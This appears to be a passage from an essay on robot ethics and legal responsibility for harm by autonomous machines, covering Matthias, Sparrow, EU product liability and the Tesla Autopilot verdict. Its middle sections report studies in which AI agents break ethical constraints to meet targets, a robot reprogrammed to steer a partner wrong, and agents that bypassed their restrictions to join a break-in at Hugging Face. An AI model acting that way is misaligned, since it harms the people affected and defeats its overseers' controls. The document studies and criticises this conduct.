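The experiment also provides limited evidence about harm outside the laboratory. Most of the computing took place on a laptop, overhead cameras tracked the robots, and the team told the rescuer where the hole was. The rescuer therefore never had to recognise a hole or a person in danger, which may be the hardest part of a real rescue. The team also did not compare the robot with a simpler precaution. A barrier round a real hole would protect two people as effectively as one, though it would have to be in place before they arrived.

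### Turning a helpful robot against people

A robot that can predict what will hurt people can also use the prediction to hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. The other had information about which button was right, predicted which one its partner was heading for, and pointed out the correct one if its partner was heading for the wrong one.

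Vanderelst and Winfield then made a very small change to the part of the program that determined which outcomes were desirable. One version made the helper ignore its partner and go for the reward. Another made it steer its partner to the wrong button, although it gained nothing from this. The rest of the program stayed the same, including the part that predicted what the partner would do.

This experiment shows that a robot's ability to predict harm is separate from its tendency to avoid it, although nobody was in danger and a game with two buttons is much simpler than caring for a patient. An unscrupulous manufacturer or a hacker could keep the robot's ability to predict harm but make it seek harm instead of avoiding it. Vanderelst and Winfield considered having each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop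 a determined person. They concluded that engineering could not prevent such misuse and that regulation and law would be needed.

People can tamper with ordinary safeguards too, for instance by taking the guard off a lawn mower. That makes the mower more dangerous but doesn't enable it to mislead its owner. A robot that understands people's fears and preferences well enough to look after them would be more useful to someone who wanted to exploit them. Scheutz's argument leaves out this risk of moral competence, which has to be weighed against any harm the competence prevents.

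### Moral judgement and conduct in language models

When Scheutz wrote, he could only hope for machines that would discuss an unfamiliar moral problem and justify an answer. Language models now do both. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI write principles for how their models should behave and use them in training. The resulting models resemble Moor's explicit ethical agent, at least in their answers, and millions of people use them. Researchers can therefore test whether a machine that can tell right from wrong also avoids doing harm.

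Researchers disagree about how good the models' moral judgement is. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines a test in which models gave disappointing answers to 1,000 moral cases. People had written a scoring guide for each case, listing what a good answer should contain. When the models wrote the guides themselves, their guides matched the human ones better than their answers had. The paper concludes that models reason about morality considerably better than earlier work suggested.

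*CORDA* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that tests based on simple prohibitions may overestimate a model's moral ability. A model can look safe because it refuses anything that resembles harm, then fail when it has to weigh one value against another. Scheutz found the same weakness in a list of forbidden actions, but here the machine learned to avoid harm from its training.

We can't tell from either result how a model behaves when it has a job to do. *ManagerBench* (2025) tested both judgement and choice. In each scenario, one option put an operational goal first and the other did not. People and models rated which option was more harmful on a scale from 1 to 7, where a score near 1 meant the option favouring the goal was much more harmful and 4 meant neither was worse.

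In the scenarios about harm to people, the human average was 2.14. The averages for the eight model versions ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, and six were below the human average. The models therefore recognised the harmful option about as well as people did, and most judged it more severely. Yet many models chose harmful options to reach their goals. The researchers concluded that the models could recognise harm but gave too little priority to avoiding it.

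Averages cannot show whether a model acts against its own judgement, because the scenarios it misjudges could be the same ones in which it chooses the harmful option. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) therefore compares judgement and action in each scenario. The model first judges, as an observer, what would be right. It then faces a matching situation as the agent, and the researchers log what it does. They call the difference between its judgement and its action a judgement-action gap.

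The paper concludes in its subtitle that post-training decides whether models act on their own moral judgement. Post-training is the later stage of development, in which a company shapes how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. If this is right, whether good judgement leads to good conduct depends on what the company trained the model to do, and judgement alone would not reliably predict conduct.

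*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar gap in agents that had to meet a performance target. Some broke ethical constraints to reach it and afterwards correctly identified their actions as unethical. The researchers think these agents went ahead because they could find no permissible way to meet the target.

The study also compared agents instructed to achieve a result with agents given only an incentive to achieve it. Most models broke the constraints at least as often when instructed as when given only the incentive. But in a later version of the study, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, broke them at least as often with only the incentive. Obedience to a bad order therefore does not fully explain their behaviour. The study recommends training models on cases where a safety constraint conflicts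 with a target, and teaching them to put the constraint first.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that act on their own, likewise concludes from the wider evidence that models can score well on tests of moral judgement and still act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure. Many tests of this behaviour use invented companies and simulated tasks, so their rates of harmful choices don't show how often deployed agents do harm. But the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and some of the agents involved had identified the attack as outside their task before they joined it.

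People also show a gap between their moral judgements and their actions, which psychologists have studied for decades. Someone can sincerely condemn lying and still lie to keep a job. The difference with machines is that a company can retrain a model, test it on thousands of such conflicts before release, and restrict what it can access.

Scheutz could fairly reply that a model which recognises harm and causes it anyway is not morally competent, because he wanted moral reasoning to control a robot's decisions and not just its answers to questions. But for models that already recognise most of the harms in these tests, better moral reasoning is unlikely to help much unless it also changes what they do. Training them to give up a goal when they can't reach it safely would address the problem more directly.

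Engineers also cannot rely on restrictions alone, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first bypassed theirs. That bypass supports Scheutz's claim that precautions fail in ways their designers did not expect, although stronger barriers and a quicker response to the alarm in June might have stopped the attack. It also gives developers a reason to want agents that will not exploit gaps they find in the barriers.

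To find out how much moral competence adds, researchers could give two versions of the same agent identical tasks and restrictions, train only one to put moral constraints before its goals, and count the harm each causes. They would also need to count the useful work each completes, because an agent that refuses every task would cause little harm but be useless.

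## Who answers for the harm

Some autonomous machines will hurt people however carefully engineers train and restrict them, and the victims will want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that in some cases nobody would be responsible.

### Machines that keep learning

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* with ordinary machines. A device's manual describes how it behaves in normal use, so a person who follows the manual controls the device and accepts responsibility for the results. If the device does something the manual does not describe, the manufacturer is responsible. If a man burns down his house during normal use of a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame its maker.

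Matthias thinks machines that learn do not fit this scheme. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
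4. Nobody else had enough control either, and society cannot realistically do without such machines.
5. Some harms will therefore have no responsible person.

One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can alter its own gait. It learns that galloping uses less battery power, gallops round a flat, and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

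The second step depends on how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps doing this while in use, the tests go out of date. It also has to make mistakes to learn, so its designer cannot remove them all.

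All this makes individual errors hard to predict, but a manufacturer can still know roughly how often errors will happen. Matthias imagines in a footnote that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee against error, which seems too quick. A drug company may know that one patient in a thousand will react badly but not which one, and we still hold it responsible for deciding to sell the drug and for the warning on the packet.

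Another of his examples weakens his argument. The designers of a program that diagnoses lung cancer made it more likely to alarm a healthy patient than to miss a cancer. That may have been the right choice, but people who choose which kind of mistake a machine will tend to make have foreseen that kind of mistake.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

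The programmers of an autonomous weapon would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a weapon that learns may act in ways they neither intended nor predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer for its choice. An army could lock up or destroy the aircraft, but Sparrow does not count this as punishment unless the machine can suffer in a way that would move us as human suffering does.

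Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can answer for it treats them "like vermin". He concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thought society would have to keep its learning machines.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is better than the comparison with parents, which is weak because children grow up and become responsible for themselves, and the aircraft does not. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they are too young to answer fully for them. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use children under 15 in fighting, so a court can convict an adult for using them at all. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets might likewise be answerable for using it.

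Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, which they call a "blank check". The victims' relatives would then know whom to ask, and that person would have a strong motive to check the weapon. But agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty, and an army might choose a scapegoat.

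### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Deborah Johnson, who denied that computers are moral agents, also denies that complex technology must leave a gap in responsibility. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), she argues that people would create any such gap themselves, by releasing machines without knowing how they will behave and by failing to settle who answers for them.

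People could be held responsible for harm caused by a robot that finds its own way around a hospital. Engineers have to test it, the hospital's buyers have to check that it fits existing procedures, and the hospital has to train the staff who run it. Designers can also build in a recorder so that, if the robot hurts a patient, investigators can find out what happened and who failed to do their part.

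This account explains well how gaps arise and how to prevent many of them. It is less helpful when everybody did their part and the robot still hurt someone, which is the case Porter examines. Porter accepts that people sometimes neither control what a machine does nor know what it will do.

In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up, and the robots adjust their speed and pressure to each person. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

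Porter traces responsibility to the decision to delegate the lifting. The manager who put the robots to work shares it with the people who designed and approved them for the job. The harm is attributable to all of them, meaning that it gives us a basis for judging them morally, but they do not necessarily deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, if they weighed only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if the purpose did not justify the risk. Tom's robot had a worthwhile purpose, and its developers had worked with physical therapists and specialists in ageing, so on Porter's account the harm could be attributable to people who deserve no blame.

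The example also shows what is wrong with Matthias's second step. Anyone who builds a machine strong enough to lift a man, and lets it adjust its own force, can foresee that it might pull too hard and can limit the force, even though nobody could have foreseen the effect of the lawnmower. Similarly, the robot dog's gallop was a surprise, but a running robot is obviously likely to knock over a toddler sooner or later. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of injury, not the exact way it happened. By that standard, many of the harms in this literature were foreseeable.

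Some of these cases also have little to do with learning. In another of Porter's examples, a missile finds and destroys the right munitions factory, but the debris contaminates a village's only clean water. If a person had steered the missile there, it would have left the same debris.

In a few remaining cases, nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or careful people foresaw the risk and reasonably accepted it. Some philosophers think we can tolerate a gap in responsibility in such cases. We already tolerate one with accidents. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

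Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, with someone to blame for each death, and that driverless cars would kill 20 with nobody to blame. Keeping human drivers so that there is always someone to blame would mean 80 more deaths a year. This is a persuasive reason to tolerate the gap in responsibility on the roads, provided that somebody investigates each death and compensates the family. It is much less persuasive in war, where leaders who know that nobody will have to answer for a killing may order more killings.

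### One broken wrist under three legal rules

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can make a company compensate a victim even if nobody at the company deserves moral blame. Asaro preferred the law because courts can decide cases without agreeing on a moral theory. How much the law helps a victim depends on which legal rule applies.

Suppose a woman crouches on the pavement to tie her shoe, and a courier company's delivery robot mistakes her for a litter bin, passes too close and breaks her wrist.

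Under negligence law, she must prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. She might win against the courier company if it ignored reports of near misses, or against the manufacturer if it never tested the robot near crouching people. The careless company pays, usually through its insurer. If both companies took reasonable care, she gets nothing from either, so negligence law does leave the kind of gap Matthias described.

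If she sues over a product defect, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect broke her wrist, but she does not have to prove carelessness. If she succeeds, the manufacturer pays. Florida's courts use two tests for a defect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Most people would expect a delivery robot not to run into somebody tying a shoe. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The woman might need an engineer to testify that a soft bumper would have saved her wrist, and the engineer's fee could exceed the compensation.

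The victim has the least to prove under strict liability for a risky activity. She has to prove only that the robot hit her and broke her wrist, and the company that runs it pays, however careful it was. Germany makes the keeper of a car liable in roughly this way. Lawyers often call liability for defects strict too, because it doesn't depend on carelessness, but the victim still has to prove the defect.

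Strict liability closes the gap in compensation because the company must pay for the harm whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The company can buy insurance and spread the cost over the price of its deliveries. But if a legislature applied this rule to robots and not to bicycle couriers, it might discourage companies from using robots even where robots injured fewer people.

### European law from December 2026

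The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software on its own was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If the courier's robot had gone on sale in 2027, the woman might be able to sue the developer of its vision software as well as the robot's manufacturer.

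She would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

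The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, contradict the third step of Matthias's argument. According to them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence, so a small part of Matthias's gap remains in European law.

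The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for people who sue over carelessness. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. If the woman wants to sue the courier company rather than the manufacturer, she has to rely mainly on her own country's rules.

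### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a death between a driver and Tesla, which made his car. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise.

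On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

Angulo and Benavides's estate made four claims against Tesla, according to a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence-side law firm WSHB.

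The claims of defective design and failure to warn went to the jury. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge thought a jury could reasonably find the design defective because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it could not handle. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

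Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and he admitted that he had not been driving safely. But Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Tesla could foresee that some drivers who trusted Autopilot would stop watching the road, even though it could not have foreseen that McGee would drop his phone that evening.

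The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The report *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* puts the verdict at $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for blameworthy conduct. The remaining $129 million or so compensates the victims. Tesla's 33 per cent of that is about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's total is therefore about $243 million, most of it punitive. Tesla objected that it had not acted with the "reckless disregard for human life" that it said Florida law requires for punitive damages.

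Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car designed to brake for obstacles outside its lane might brake for no reason and cause a collision. Uber had a similar concern about false alarms before the Tempe crash. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads, which would not have made the car brake more often.

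The $243 million verdict against Tesla may not survive. In early November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to vacate it, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. Failing that, they ask the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million if it counts only Tesla's share. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's (2026) *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

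If the verdict against Tesla stands, it will show that a court can make a manufacturer pay without excusing a careless driver. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel. But the Tesla case concerned missing safeguards and warnings, so it does not show how a court would handle harm caused by a machine's unexpected learned behavior, the kind of accident that worried Matthias most.

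### Blaming the machine

If the delivery robot were a moral agent, the woman with the broken wrist could blame it, but it would have no money to pay her. A legislature could require every robot to have its own insurance or compensation fund, which might help her a good deal. But the scheme would work even if the robot were not a moral agent, and the money would still come from people and companies.

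Asaro warned that blaming the robot could give people an excuse. In replying to Matthias, Johnson warned about the word "autonomous". Engineers may call a drone autonomous because it can take off, land and navigate by itself, even though an operator has to keep watching it. Anyone who confuses this with moral autonomy may conclude that the operator is less responsible.

Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the suggestion and ordered the airline to pay.

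The companies in the more serious cases have blamed people rather than their machines. Tesla blamed McGee, and OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT. Denying that machines are moral agents would not stop a company from shifting the blame to a driver or a user. A court has to examine the company's conduct, as the Miami jury did.

Machines might one day deserve some blame, though Sparrow doubts it. Sparrow points out that a machine we could really punish would also have moral claims on us, so an army would have to care about its loss as it would about a soldier's. Porter thinks a future machine that had learned to act out of concern for others could bear a marginal share of responsibility. The people who delegated the task to it would still share the responsibility.
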